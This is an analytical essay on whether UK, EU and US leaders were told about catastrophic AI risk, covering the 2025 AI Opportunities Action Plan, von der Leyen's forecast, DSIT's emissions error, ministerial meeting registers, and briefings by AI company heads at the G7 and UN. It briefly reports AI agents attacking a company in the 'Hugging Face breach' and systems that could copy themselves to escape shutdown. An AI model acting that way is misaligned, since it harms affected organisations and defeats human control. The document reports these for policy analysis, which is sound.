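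Clifford doesn't mention loss of control, engineered pathogens or mass death. He comes closest when he writes, in a passage on regulation, that government must protect citizens from "the most significant risks presented by AI". He doesn't say what those risks are, and he adds that protecting citizens must not block the path to AI's potential. Elsewhere in the plan, he mostly treats risk as something the state should accept more of. He recommends tolerance for "scientific and technical risk" when backing new companies, suggests a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could override sector regulators, and concludes that government must be ready "to absorb some risk".

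The omission is odd because Clifford accepts the early steps of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. He notes that the frontier models of 2024 used 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2019, and he expects similar growth by 2029. He predicts that systems able to plan and act towards an objective will arrive "very soon". He then turns to national champions rather than asking whether people could control such systems, which is the natural next question.

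His central argument is that investing in AI is an "asymmetric bet", because Britain benefits whether or not AI progress continues. If progress slows, Britain still benefits from its infrastructure and from existing AI. If progress continues, a country with a stake in advanced AI helps to shape it, while other countries have to live with decisions made abroad. But a third possibility is that progress continues and the systems escape control or help somebody build a weapon.

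Adding that case would not necessarily reverse the conclusion. If other countries would build the same systems anyway, Britain would presumably rather have some influence over them, which Clifford lists among the benefits of a stake. But if British compute led to dangerous systems being built sooner, or helped a careless developer, investing would also carry a very large possible loss, and the bet would no longer be so lopsided. Clifford doesn't say which of these he believes.

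He writes that experts "on balance" expect rapid progress to continue. He does not say what experts think about the danger, although the 2023 AI Impacts survey was available by then. None of the plan's 21 footnotes, which range from graduate numbers to school hacking contests, concerns the dangers of advanced AI. The evidence for the benefits is uneven. Two estimates of the working time that AI saves rest on "business leader interviews", and the claim that AI could add £400bn to the economy by 2030 comes from a consultancy's report on Google's impact in Britain.

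Clifford's Recommendation 23 is to keep expanding AISI, then still called the AI Safety Institute, including its model testing and foundational safety research. But his recommendation on growth zones would not make a site's planning approval or power depend on AISI having tested the models trained there. He comes closer to setting such a condition at the end, where the new unit would offer frontier companies investment, sites, public data and help with recruitment. In exchange, it should secure "economic upside from, and influence on, governance of frontier AI". Influence could mean anything from attending a meeting to independent tests or the power to shut systems down.

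### The government's response

Ministers went further than Clifford in their formal response, which DSIT published on the same day, 13 January 2025. They answered recommendation 23 by promising to consult on legislation to protect the country from "the critical risks associated with the next generation of the most powerful AI models". They also intended to give AISI a basis in law. They didn't define the critical risks, and in the same sentence they gave regulatory certainty and growth as reasons for legislating. Still, the government was evidently aware that frontier models could be dangerous when the plan came out.

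The UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), the press release for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, announced that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, would take forward "all 50 recommendations". In its formal response, the government only partly agreed with the recommendations on a national media data set and on visas for AI graduates, and it answered the one on copyright by pointing to a consultation. *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*, a commentary by the law firm Wiggin, therefore counts 47 of the 50 as agreed. None of the three exceptions concerns catastrophic risk. In a progress report a year later, DSIT said that 38 actions were complete.

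The launch focused on speed. Starmer said that Britain must "move fast", and Kyle regretted that the country had been "curious and often cautious bystanders". Three companies had committed £14bn of investment.

Ministers did attach conditions to the infrastructure, but these concerned jobs and electricity rather than safety. They made the first growth zone, at the UK Atomic Energy Authority's headquarters in Culham, subject to a partnership with a private developer that would benefit the local area, fusion research and national AI infrastructure. The data centre there would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 500. Ministers would consider regional growth and energy needs when choosing later zones. Since they already made their backing conditional, they could also have required safety testing.

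In July 2025 the department published a Compute Roadmap. The evidence for it is in DSIT's *Compute evidence annex* (2025), which uses projections from the consultancy McKinsey. They show demand for data-centre power rising from 1.8 gigawatts in 2024 to as much as 13.6 in 2035, and a possible shortfall of 5 gigawatts by 2030. The annex presents that shortfall as a threat to national security, growth and Britain's position in AI. It has a section on the environmental effects of compute but none on harm from the AI systems the compute would run.

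### Von der Leyen and human reasoning

Outsiders can rarely trace a leader's statement about AI to its sources. One exception is a claim by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which launched InvestAI.

In February 2025, von der Leyen told the AI Action Summit in Paris that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). She said that past summits had laid the groundwork for AI safety and that this one was about action. On 20 May, she used "we" instead of "some" when giving a similar forecast (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but "now we expect this to happen already next year".

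She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU had allocated 90% of the money in advance, and she cited AI, floods and heatwaves as things planners couldn't foresee. She also proposed a fund that would invest in AI among other technologies. She drew no conclusion about safety, though one seems warranted if machines will reason nearly as well as people by the end of 2026.

On 10 November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, published an open letter asking her to withdraw the statement. According to the letter, as reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the Commission had disclosed that she relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The signatories called these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They also warned that she was helping to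 inflate a speculative bubble, according to The National (2025).

The letter had 73 signatories at publication, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 a week later. They asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, check AI companies' marketing claims and seek impartial scientific evidence. According to a second-hand paraphrase, the Commission replied that she had been describing responsible planning for rapid development and had not made a firm prediction. That explanation fits the purpose of the speech better than its wording, because she said "we expect", and planning for something that might happen next year doesn't require telling an audience to expect it.

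Her sourcing was poor, whether or not the claim is true. All three men run companies that attract more money if people believe it. The Commission had good reason to listen to them, because they see new models, or orders for the chips to train them, before outsiders do. But it also needed someone without a stake to check what they said, and the letter's account of the disclosure mentions no researcher, survey or official assessment. The Commission may have disclosed only the sources for one sentence, so von der Leyen could have heard other views elsewhere.

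An independent adviser might also have noticed that some of the 24 years von der Leyen took off the forecast may have come from switching to an easier milestone. "Around 2050" is close to the dates that AI Impacts respondents gave in 2022 and 2023 for machines that outperform people at every task. Approaching human reasoning is much easier than that.

The claim has proved more accurate than its critics probably expected. By late summer 2026, AI was helping to solve long-open mathematical problems and, by Anthropic's own figures, doing about a quarter of the company's research with only high-level supervision. The rest still needed closer human involvement, and success in mathematics and programming, where answers are comparatively easy to check, may not carry over to judgement in unfamiliar situations. There is no agreed test for whether AI can "approach human reasoning". 2026 was a good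 guess if the phrase means matching specialists on many hard, well-defined problems, but the evidence is much less clear if it means reasoning as reliably as a person across ordinary life and work.

Von der Leyen's claim was roughly right but still poorly sourced, because in May 2025 she had no independent way of knowing whether the chief executives were right. She also used only part of what they said. Amodei pairs his forecasts of powerful AI with warnings about what it could do, but her budget speech included only the forecast.

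The signatories thought she took speculation about superhuman machines too seriously, not that she had neglected catastrophe. *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission to retract AI*, a repost of the letter's announcement, lists the harms they wanted attention for: discrimination, violations of privacy, and psychological and environmental damage. By their reasoning, a speech about human extinction that relied on the same three chief executives would have been just as unsound.

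*AI Hype is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) argues that the Commission's AI Continent investment plan contains the same speculation, citing its expectation that the next generation of frontier models will bring a leap in capabilities. If the paper is right, exaggerated forecasts are influencing how public money is spent. Evan Hubinger and other worried researchers think the forecasts are roughly correct, in which case the Commission has acted on the promised benefits and left out the danger. An adequate briefing would have given von der Leyen both criticisms, which she could not have got from a chip company's sales forecast.

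### Britain's emissions estimate

Carbon emissions are far easier to estimate than the chance of catastrophe. Analysts multiply the electricity that data centres use by the carbon emitted per unit of electricity. Both figures are uncertain for future years, but the method is undisputed and the arithmetic is easy to check.

In the original annex of 17 July 2025, DSIT estimated that AI compute could emit between 0.025 million and 0.142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2035, less than 0.05% of the British total. The figure stood until March 2026, when Gabbatiss (2026) showed that it was implausible in the Carbon Brief article *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*. The high estimate assumed 11.2 gigawatts of AI data centres. Running at 90% of capacity, they would use about 88 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so 0.142 million tonnes implies 1.6 grams of carbon dioxide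 per kilowatt-hour. Even at the government's 2030 target for the electricity grid, 50 grams, they would emit about 4.4 million tonnes a year, 31 times the high estimate. Gabbatiss also found that companies had reported higher emissions in planning applications for a single data centre than DSIT had estimated for all AI data centres together.

DSIT deleted its emissions estimate after Carbon Brief contacted it. DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026), a list of corrections dated 23 April, gives a new estimate of 34 million to 123 million tonnes over the ten years from 2025 to 2035, or 0.9–3.4% of projected British emissions.

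The figures of 0.142 million and 123 million tonnes cover different periods, so the nearly 900-fold gap between them overstates the error. Computer Weekly's *DSIT gets sums badly wrong on AI datacentre carbon footprint* (2026) treats the old figure as annual and the new one as a ten-year total. The percentages support that reading, since 0.142 million tonnes is 0.05% of 284 million, roughly one year of British emissions. Averaged over ten years, the new range is 3.4 million to 12.3 million tonnes a year.

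| Estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, for the year 2035 | 0.025 million tonnes | 0.142 million tonnes |
| April 2026, total for 2025–2035 | 34 million tonnes | 123 million tonnes |
| April 2026, average per year | 3.4 million tonnes | 12.3 million tonnes |
| Increase, average year against old figure | 136-fold | 87-fold |

The estimate rose about a hundredfold. The comparison is rough because the old figure covered only 2035, and DSIT expects annual emissions to be falling by then.

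The corrected text seems to contain another mistake. It projects that AI compute in Britain will consume 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres of water in 2035. The United Kingdom's total annual rainfall is only about 0.28 trillion cubic metres (about 1.15 metres over 244,000 square kilometres). The unit should probably be litres, which would make the figure a thousand times smaller and give a believable few litres per kilowatt-hour.

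DSIT built its model using demand projections from McKinsey and help from an analyst on secondment from Cambridge Econometrics. The correction notice attributes the changes to new analysis under "routine review" and doesn't say what went wrong. When an MP asked how the government would square the new estimates with its carbon budget, energy minister Shanks (2026) answered in *Carbon Emissions* that growth in data-centre demand was "inherently uncertain". Demand is uncertain, but DSIT's low and high scenarios for total capacity in 2035 differ by less than a factor of two, so that uncertainty can't account for a hundredfold revision.

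For about eight months, a minister who asked how the build-out would affect emissions could have received an official answer that was wrong by a factor of around a hundred. The error shows that a badly wrong number could get through a department's checks and into the case for a national programme. It doesn't show that the government's advice on AI safety was equally bad, since AISI has its own specialists and had no part in the emissions model that the annex describes. Carbon Brief caught the error because DSIT had published the number along with the capacity behind it. Outsiders can't check an estimate of catastrophic risk in this way if officials kept it private or never made one.

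### What silence in a document can show

Compared directly, the British and European documents are much more specific about growth, energy and competition than about any danger from AI itself.

| Document | Does it name catastrophic risk? | Evidence cited on that risk | Conditions on support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford's plan, January 2025 | No, only "the most significant risks" | None | No safety requirements; seeks unspecified influence over frontier AI in return for support |
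| Government response, January 2025 | Mentions "critical risks" of the most powerful models, undefined | None given with the promise | First growth zone depends on local, fusion and infrastructure benefits; consultation promised on a law for powerful models |
| Von der Leyen's budget speech, May 2025 | No | None | EU funds depend on the rule of law and agreed milestones, with nothing on AI safety |
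| British compute evidence annex, July 2025 | No section on it | No section on it | Sets out analysis to inform the roadmap |

These results can't be generalized to the American, French or Australian build-outs, or to the legal texts behind InvestAI. Those governments may have handled the risk differently, so their documents need to be read separately.

An investment document that doesn't mention catastrophic risk still shows how a government chose to justify its spending in public. An MP or local councillor who relied on the document would have learned nothing from it about that risk. The omission is also fair evidence that no safety condition existed at that stage, because companies can only obey a requirement that somebody has written down. A later contract could still add one.

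An investment document's failure to mention catastrophic risk is weak evidence that a leader had not heard about it in private. Kyle's foreword to Clifford's plan mentions AI safety only as a field in which Britain has already led, but a month later he wrote about dangerous models himself. An author may leave out a danger because the document is meant to attract investors, because another part of government handles it, or because ministers have considered it and decided it is remote.

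A mention of risk in a document can also mislead readers about what a leader knows. Starmer signed the foreword to the response that contains the promise on "critical risks", but the promise is in one entry of a table of 50, and he could have signed without reading that entry.

An investment document that omits catastrophic risk is only weak evidence that a government was uninformed if informed governments would usually omit it too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that a prime minister was properly briefed. If 80% of promotional plans from briefed governments omit the risk, and 95% of those from unbriefed governments do, an omission lowers that chance only to 46%. For a document meant to list what could go wrong, suppose that only 20% of briefed governments would omit catastrophe, while the figure for unbriefed governments stays at 95%. An omission would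 then lower the chance from 50% to 17%.

Clifford's plan is close to the promotional kind. The evidence annex falls somewhere in between, since it is analytical and examines one kind of side effect. The business case for a growth zone, or a Treasury note on the risks of a spending decision, would be much better evidence, but governments often keep such papers private. The source of von der Leyen's claim became public only because somebody repeatedly asked the Commission for it. Until then, as far as outsiders knew, her "we expect" could have been the considered view of the Commission's own scientists.

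## Who leaders and ministers meet

British ministers' contacts are easier to trace than von der Leyen's sources were. Each quarter, government departments list the outside organisations that every minister met, with the date and a brief note of the purpose. The lists show who had a chance to tell a minister about catastrophic risk, but they seldom show whether anyone did.

### What the registers leave out

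DSIT (2026) published a list of meetings for October to December 2025. In a typical entry, Liz Kendall, then the science and technology secretary, met the data-centre company CoreWeave "to discuss AI infrastructure". The entry omits how long the meeting lasted and what anyone said. The list also has ten entries for Kendall on 26 November about the industry's reaction to the Budget, which could be ten calls or a single one. Earlier that month, 20 guests attended a roundtable for National Engineering Day, including a representative of Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. The list doesn't name the representative, so it is unclear whether Kendall spoke to Bengio.

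Informal contacts, ordinary MPs' meetings and special advisers' meetings with companies are missing altogether. A separate register of lobbyists covers only firms that lobby for clients. Twelve AI organisations are listed there as clients, but a company doesn't have to register its own staff who lobby for it.

The biggest gap in the lists for this question is meetings with the government's own experts. The lists cover outside organisations, and AISI was part of DSIT, so AISI's director could have briefed a minister on frontier AI every week without any of those meetings being listed. The lists therefore show which outsiders a minister met, but they cannot show that the minister was uninformed.

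### Counting the meetings

In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author made the widest count of ministers' AI-related meetings. They found at least 530 across all departments in ministers' disclosures from October 2024 to December 2025. DSIT held 314, about five a week, and heard 8.7 industry voices for each non-industry voice. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings at DSIT, while all non-industry voices combined had 28.

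The authors have an interest in the result. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI briefs politicians on the risk of extinction from AI, and it commented on a draft of the post. The authors disclose this, but their post recommends more funding for ControlAI, and a large imbalance in access supports that recommendation.

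DSIT's own files support the total of 314 meetings reported by lgonza and the co-author better than their ratio of industry to non-industry meetings. In the last quarter of 2025, about 75 entries mention AI in their purpose, a little above the quarterly average of 63 implied by that total. About 56 of these meetings were with companies, investors or trade groups, roughly three times the 19 or so with universities, charities, public bodies, a trade union and individuals, including Elton John, whose meeting was about copyright. The list that DSIT (2025) published for January to March 2025 has ten more AI meetings between Feryal Clark, a junior minister, and academics, think tanks or the Trades Union Congress (TUC). Counted this way, these two of the five quarters together already contain more than 28 non-industry meetings, so lgonza and the co-author presumably used a narrower definition. Industry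 gets most of the meetings on either count, but the ratio is about three to one or nearly nine to one depending on who counts as an independent voice.

In the last quarter of 2025, 15 entries mention AI infrastructure in the meeting's stated purpose, all of them for meetings with companies. Three mention AI safety. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, held those three meetings, with the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Stanford University; and Mila, on the International AI Safety Report. No entry for Kendall, who ran the department, mentions AI safety. In the first quarter of 2025, when the government launched Clifford's plan, no entry mentions AI safety, although about a dozen concern online safety.

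These labels can mislead too. On 9 January 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, attended an expert group on engineering biology, as did the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks. The group may well have discussed engineered pathogens, but the meeting's stated purpose doesn't show whether it did.

The same list shows how ministers divided their meetings just before the launch. Between 6 and 8 January, Peter Kyle, the secretary of state, discussed the plan's objectives with Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, the chip designer AMD and the data-centre builder Nscale. Critics and civil society groups, which were more likely to object, met his junior minister, Clark, on 9 and 10 January. They included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the TUC. Clark also met several companies and trade groups on those days. The government published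 the plan on Monday 13 January. It must have been nearly finished when the meetings took place, so they cannot have changed much.

*Revealed*, an investigation by the British newsletter Democracy for Sale, covers July to December 2024. It counts 90 meetings between ministers and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 47 between those firms and senior officials, and 24 between ministers and two technology lobby groups. The total is 161, about six a week. These meetings concerned every kind of technology business, and the period overlaps with lgonza's, so the two totals can't be added.

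Comparable figures for other countries are hard to find. Vidal (2025) and a colleague spent more than a year asking seven European governments for records of their meetings with big technology companies about AI. Spain's economy ministry refused to release minutes because it considered them internal notes. Denmark's digital ministry said nobody had taken any. Germany's chancellery objected to the effort required, and Britain's DSIT objected to the cost. Vidal found meetings with the EU's institutions relatively easy to trace, but didn't produce a count comparable to the British ones.

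### Why ministers meet companies

DSIT told Democracy for Sale that it made "no apologies for regularly engaging with the sector", and pointed to £44bn of AI investment in a year. That answer is good enough for many of these meetings, because a minister who wants a data centre has to talk to the people who would build it. Companies also have information that officials can't easily get elsewhere, such as how much power the next training run will need or how an unreleased model behaved in tests. Even lgonza and the co-author accept that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and doesn't prove undue influence.

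The defence explains less well where ministers get their advice. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, complained that the government seemed to think only people "with something to sell" had something to say. Ministers don't need to hear from sceptics and worried researchers as often as from companies, since two or three long conversations might cover the range of expert views. But someone has to arrange those conversations, and companies have staff whose job is to ask for meetings.

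### What Peter Kyle's papers show

Officials usually write a minister a briefing before a meeting and a readout afterwards. Both are much better evidence than an entry in a list of meetings. DSIT's *FOI2025-00300*, a partial release under the Freedom of Information Act, includes both for Kyle's 2024 meetings with Microsoft, the competition regulator and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. For a roundtable on AI regulation, it includes only the briefing, so the public can see how officials prepared Kyle but not what the guests told him. The requester had also asked about a meeting with Amazon that July, but none of the released papers covers it.

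Democracy for Sale obtained papers on two other meetings. On 24 July 2024, less than three weeks after the election, Kyle and half a dozen officials met Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for 25 minutes. They mostly discussed putting AI into public services, especially health care. Hassabis agreed to act as a "sense check" from industry on the government's work on "AI opportunities, legislation and safety".

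Safety came up as one of the subjects on which a developer would check the government's thinking, although governments normally check manufacturers. Hassabis could probably spot a technical error in a safety law faster than most civil servants, but his company would have to obey that law, so an independent specialist would have been a useful second check.

In September, Kyle and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had a call with four Amazon Web Services executives. The regulator was then investigating the company's position in cloud computing and Amazon's investment in Anthropic. Kyle called himself the "sector's champion" and said that he "would advocate" for Amazon. Later that month, the regulator decided not to pursue the Anthropic case, though the published extracts do not show that Kyle caused this.

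Neither account includes a warning about mass death or loss of control. Officials heavily redacted many of the papers, so someone may have given such a warning. But the extracts show what kind of conversations these were, and a company asking a minister for help with its regulator has little reason to bring up the worst harm its industry could cause.

### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

Advisers can influence a leader without appearing in any list of meetings. Clifford had almost 500 private business interests, mainly in technology and AI, while he was the government's AI adviser, according to Democracy for Sale. He left that post in 2025 but continued to chair the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside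 North America, The Stack reported, and he planned to remain ARIA's chair.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan two days later. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made, how they would stop valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having Clifford step out of the room. Anthropic said there was no conflict, according to Figueiredo's *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (2026). On 7 September, five days after the announcement, Clifford said he would resign from ARIA. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, asked the government to publish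 its assessment and complained that the department hadn't told his committee about the resignation.

The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied to Onwurah on 18 September that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and he could not use what he learned at ARIA to help the company. He would stay until 6 November under stricter terms, which barred new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic and required a report to the department every fortnight. McDonald described the assessment but didn't include it. He left the AI minister to reply separately to Onwurah's questions about AI safety, including whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face breach.

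The affair is weak evidence about the 2025 investment plan. Clifford joined Anthropic about 20 months after he published the plan, and nothing in the letters suggests that he was talking to the company while he wrote it. He knew about catastrophic risk, because he had helped to organise Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety. Anthropic warns of catastrophe more often than most of its rivals, so a wish to favour the company is unlikely to explain why the plan left the subject out.

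Clifford's investments are more relevant. Someone with hundreds of interests in technology gains if the whole sector grows, and a rule about one company doesn't address that. A prime minister can still learn a lot from such an adviser, but an adviser with no money in the sector might have noticed that Clifford's "asymmetric bet" left out the case in which AI escapes control.

### The lunch in Évian

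Ministers who meet only AI companies can still hear about the danger, because the companies' leaders have been warning governments since at least 2023, when Rishi Sunak met several of them. On 10 February 2025 Kyle met Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The stated purposes were AI policy, Britain's AI industry and an agreement with Anthropic. Kyle's written warning about dangerous models dates from the same month, and he could have heard about the danger from any of the three or from AISI.

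In 2026 the warnings reached heads of government directly. On 17 June Altman, Amodei and Hassabis joined the leaders of the G7, a group of large democratic economies, for lunch in Évian, France. According to the G7 Research Group, this was the first working session that heads of AI companies had attended with the group's leaders. Exame's *No encontro do G7, Claude e ChatGPT entram na mesa dos líderes* (2026) names eight other industry guests, all company executives. Donald Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, and Emmanuel Macron sat between Amodei and the head of Salesforce, a software company.

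The lunch was closed to the press, but Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed some of the remarks. Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Hassabis said the world was in the "foothills of the singularity", meaning it was approaching a point where AI changes everything too fast for people to predict. He wanted a US-led standards body. According to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026), Amodei asked for cooperation against cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and for limits on the chip trade that would exclude China.

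Altman also proposed an international forum that would provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks". The leaders had no known impartial source at the lunch, where everyone known to have briefed them on the risk ran a company that depended on their permits, chip policy or business. Altman also met separately with many of the leaders, who repeatedly told him that they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners.

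The leaders' public comments were mostly about access. Five days before the lunch, the US government had forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline under export controls. Macron welcomed American recognition that such models could be dangerous, but called the response nationalist. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, wanted to depend less on a handful of suppliers, according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*. Macron did say regulation had become imperative, but the lunch produced no binding agreement, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026).

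A leader who hears that AI is extremely powerful and that a foreign government may cut off the supply could decide to demand safety tests or to build data centres at home. Capacity's report describes governments committing billions to domestic data centres. A warning about AI can therefore strengthen the case for building them, particularly if nobody the leader meets explains how this might add to the risk.

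### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. Much of the audience was made up of foreign ministers rather than heads of government. Bengio and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also spoke. Their remarks appear in ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* and Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026).

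| Speaker | Danger he described | What he wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | People lose control of the future to AI, or too few people hold the power | International standards, quick reporting of incidents, secure channels for sharing them |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Terrorists make biological weapons, or models outgrow their developers' control | A ban on using AI for biological weapons, common tests, incident reporting |
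| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | AI agents attack companies, as OpenAI's had attacked his | More open-source AI for defence |
| Yoshua Bengio, researcher | A race between developers threatens every country | Binding international rules |

Altman and Amodei both gave governments clear warnings that a salesman would not normally want them to hear. Altman said "We could lose control of the future to AI", so a minister could hardly claim that nobody had mentioned the risk. Amodei said that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole".

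But each company's remedy suited its business. Hugging Face distributes open-source models, and Delangue concluded that the world needed more of them. After his warning, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had the industry's best record on preventing such risks. Altman recommended a "middle path" between blind optimism and "doomerism", which makes OpenAI's position sound moderate. Amodei and Altman both promised to slow down if they saw a threat. ABC News reported that both their companies had released new models in the week since they first called for pacing the technology.

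Bengio made an argument that the company heads had not. He said governments should not accept "the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race", because the race comes from the companies' own choices. This challenges the argument that others would build anyway. Altman partly agreed, telling the Council that OpenAI didn't believe it was locked in a race that prevented it from slowing down. If that is true, American developers have less of an excuse for not slowing down than leaders often assume, though neither Altman nor Bengio could speak for Chinese developers.

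A year earlier the Council had heard about AI from the UN secretary-general, Bengio and the computer science professor Yejin Choi, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Independent speakers will evidently come when a chair invites them.

### Whether company warnings are enough

A prime minister who had attended both meetings and remembered everything reported from them would know that AI might help terrorists and might escape control, and that the people building it wanted governments to set rules. The prime minister would therefore meet the first test of adequate information, which is being told of the risk.

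They would know much less about how experts disagree. None of the reported remarks includes a probability of catastrophe, so the prime minister would not have learned how widely researchers' estimates vary. Nobody at either meeting is reported to have argued that the danger is overblown, or that companies exaggerate it to impress investors. Nor did the company heads argue for halting development of the most powerful systems, which some of their former staff support. The speakers differed over remedies, but all of them ran AI companies except Bengio, who has long been worried about AI.

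The warnings also came after the first round of decisions, since Britain's plan and InvestAI were both over a year old at the time of the lunch. Permits and contracts were still to come, including any that Andy Burnham would approve after his own calls with company heads later in 2026.

A company's warning deserves more weight when the company asks for something that would hurt its own business. If it told a government to refuse it a permit, a leader could take that as strong evidence that the company was worried. International testing standards would hurt it much less, especially if it is a large developer that already runs such tests and has smaller rivals that may not. In the reported remarks from Évian and New York, none of the company heads asked governments to make support for data centres depend on safety tests. They may well be sincere, but a leader can't tell from their requests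 whether they are sincere or are giving warnings that suit their companies.

Leaders would be even worse informed if they didn't meet AI companies at all. OpenAI had records of what its agents did before the Hugging Face breach that no outside professor could have supplied. But once developers have provided the facts about their systems, leaders need people with nothing to sell to judge how dangerous those systems are. Even Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, who told the Security Council he opposed a global regulator, said governments should build up their own expertise.

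## What Donald Trump has been told about AI risk

Kratsios is one of several people who advise Donald Trump on AI, and they disagree with one another. Very little of their advice is on the record. Outsiders know about it mostly from what Trump has said and from journalists, whose sources usually insisted on anonymity.

### A demonstration in Las Vegas

The earliest detailed account is of a June 2024 campaign stop in Las Vegas, where two OpenAI executives, Greg Brockman and Brad Lightcap, showed Trump a preview of Sora, a tool for generating images and video. He and Brockman used it to picture a golf course on the moon. Trump asked what would happen if foreign adversaries used AI to impersonate him, and the executives assured him that safeguards such as watermarks could minimise the danger. *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times,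 attributes the story to unnamed people familiar with the meeting.

Trump's question was a good one, because a convincing fake of a president could do great harm before anyone exposed it. But the people who answered were selling the product, and no report of the meeting mentions engineered pathogens or AI systems that escape control. He may well have heard about those risks elsewhere. As far as anyone knows, though, he heard nothing at the meeting that gave him reason to attach safety conditions to Stargate, the data-centre project of OpenAI and its partners that he announced in January 2025.

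### The dispute over the June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was so good at finding unknown weaknesses in computer systems that the company could share it only with trusted partners. Trump's advisers then fought for months over what to do. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wanted stronger protections. Bessent met Wall Street leaders to hear how exposed their firms were, and later helped draft a plan for an independent regulator that would vet AI models, much as an industry body oversees American stockbrokers. Kratsios and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, who has kept in contact with him, argued that regulation could stifle innovation. Almost all of this comes from unnamed people who described confidential discussions to Bloomberg.

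Early drafts of an executive order would have forced companies to share their models with the government before release. According to the same unnamed people, Sacks found one draft too restrictive and telephoned Trump to stop it. Trump objected publicly in mid-May, telling reporters that the order "could have been a blocker, and I want to make sure that it's not". On 2 June he signed a compromise that lets the government review models up to 30 days before release if companies choose to submit them.

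Trump considered a proposal for tighter checks and rejected it because he thought it would slow the industry down. He had probably heard much more about hacking than about loss of control, because Mythos's hacking ability had started the dispute. Some of his advisers had wider worries. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*, citing an unnamed senior figure in the AI industry, reports that Bessent and Cairncross's office were the most concerned about an unchecked "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself beyond human control. The article doesn't report that either raised the subject with Trump.

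Trump's government acted against a single company even while he resisted general rules. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's newest models offline, and it lifted them in early July. Between those dates, company heads warned Trump at the G7 lunch in Évian. Their warnings are much better documented than anything his advisers told him in private.

### Public dismissals and a private dinner

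After Coxon's resignation in September, reporters asked Trump about the danger. "It's going to be fine," he told one of them. "We'll always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom." On 10 September a reporter asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He replied, "No, I don't have any", and said he was concerned about losing to China, which he claimed the United States led by about a year.

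Trump's language then hardened. On 13 September, while visiting Ireland, he said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm*. Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reported that he wrote the next day that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX". That day he also called a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needs. The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) quotes him as also claiming that day that there was a "SICK conspiracy" and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.

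The remark about the gear is the most revealing of these because it concerns how people would stop a dangerous system. Coxon told CBS News that unplugging a computer might fail because a system that had already copied itself to other computers would keep running. A sceptic could answer that frontier models need a lot of specialised hardware, so the copies might have few places to run. Trump gave no sign of knowing either argument, though a quip to a reporter is weak evidence of what he has been told.

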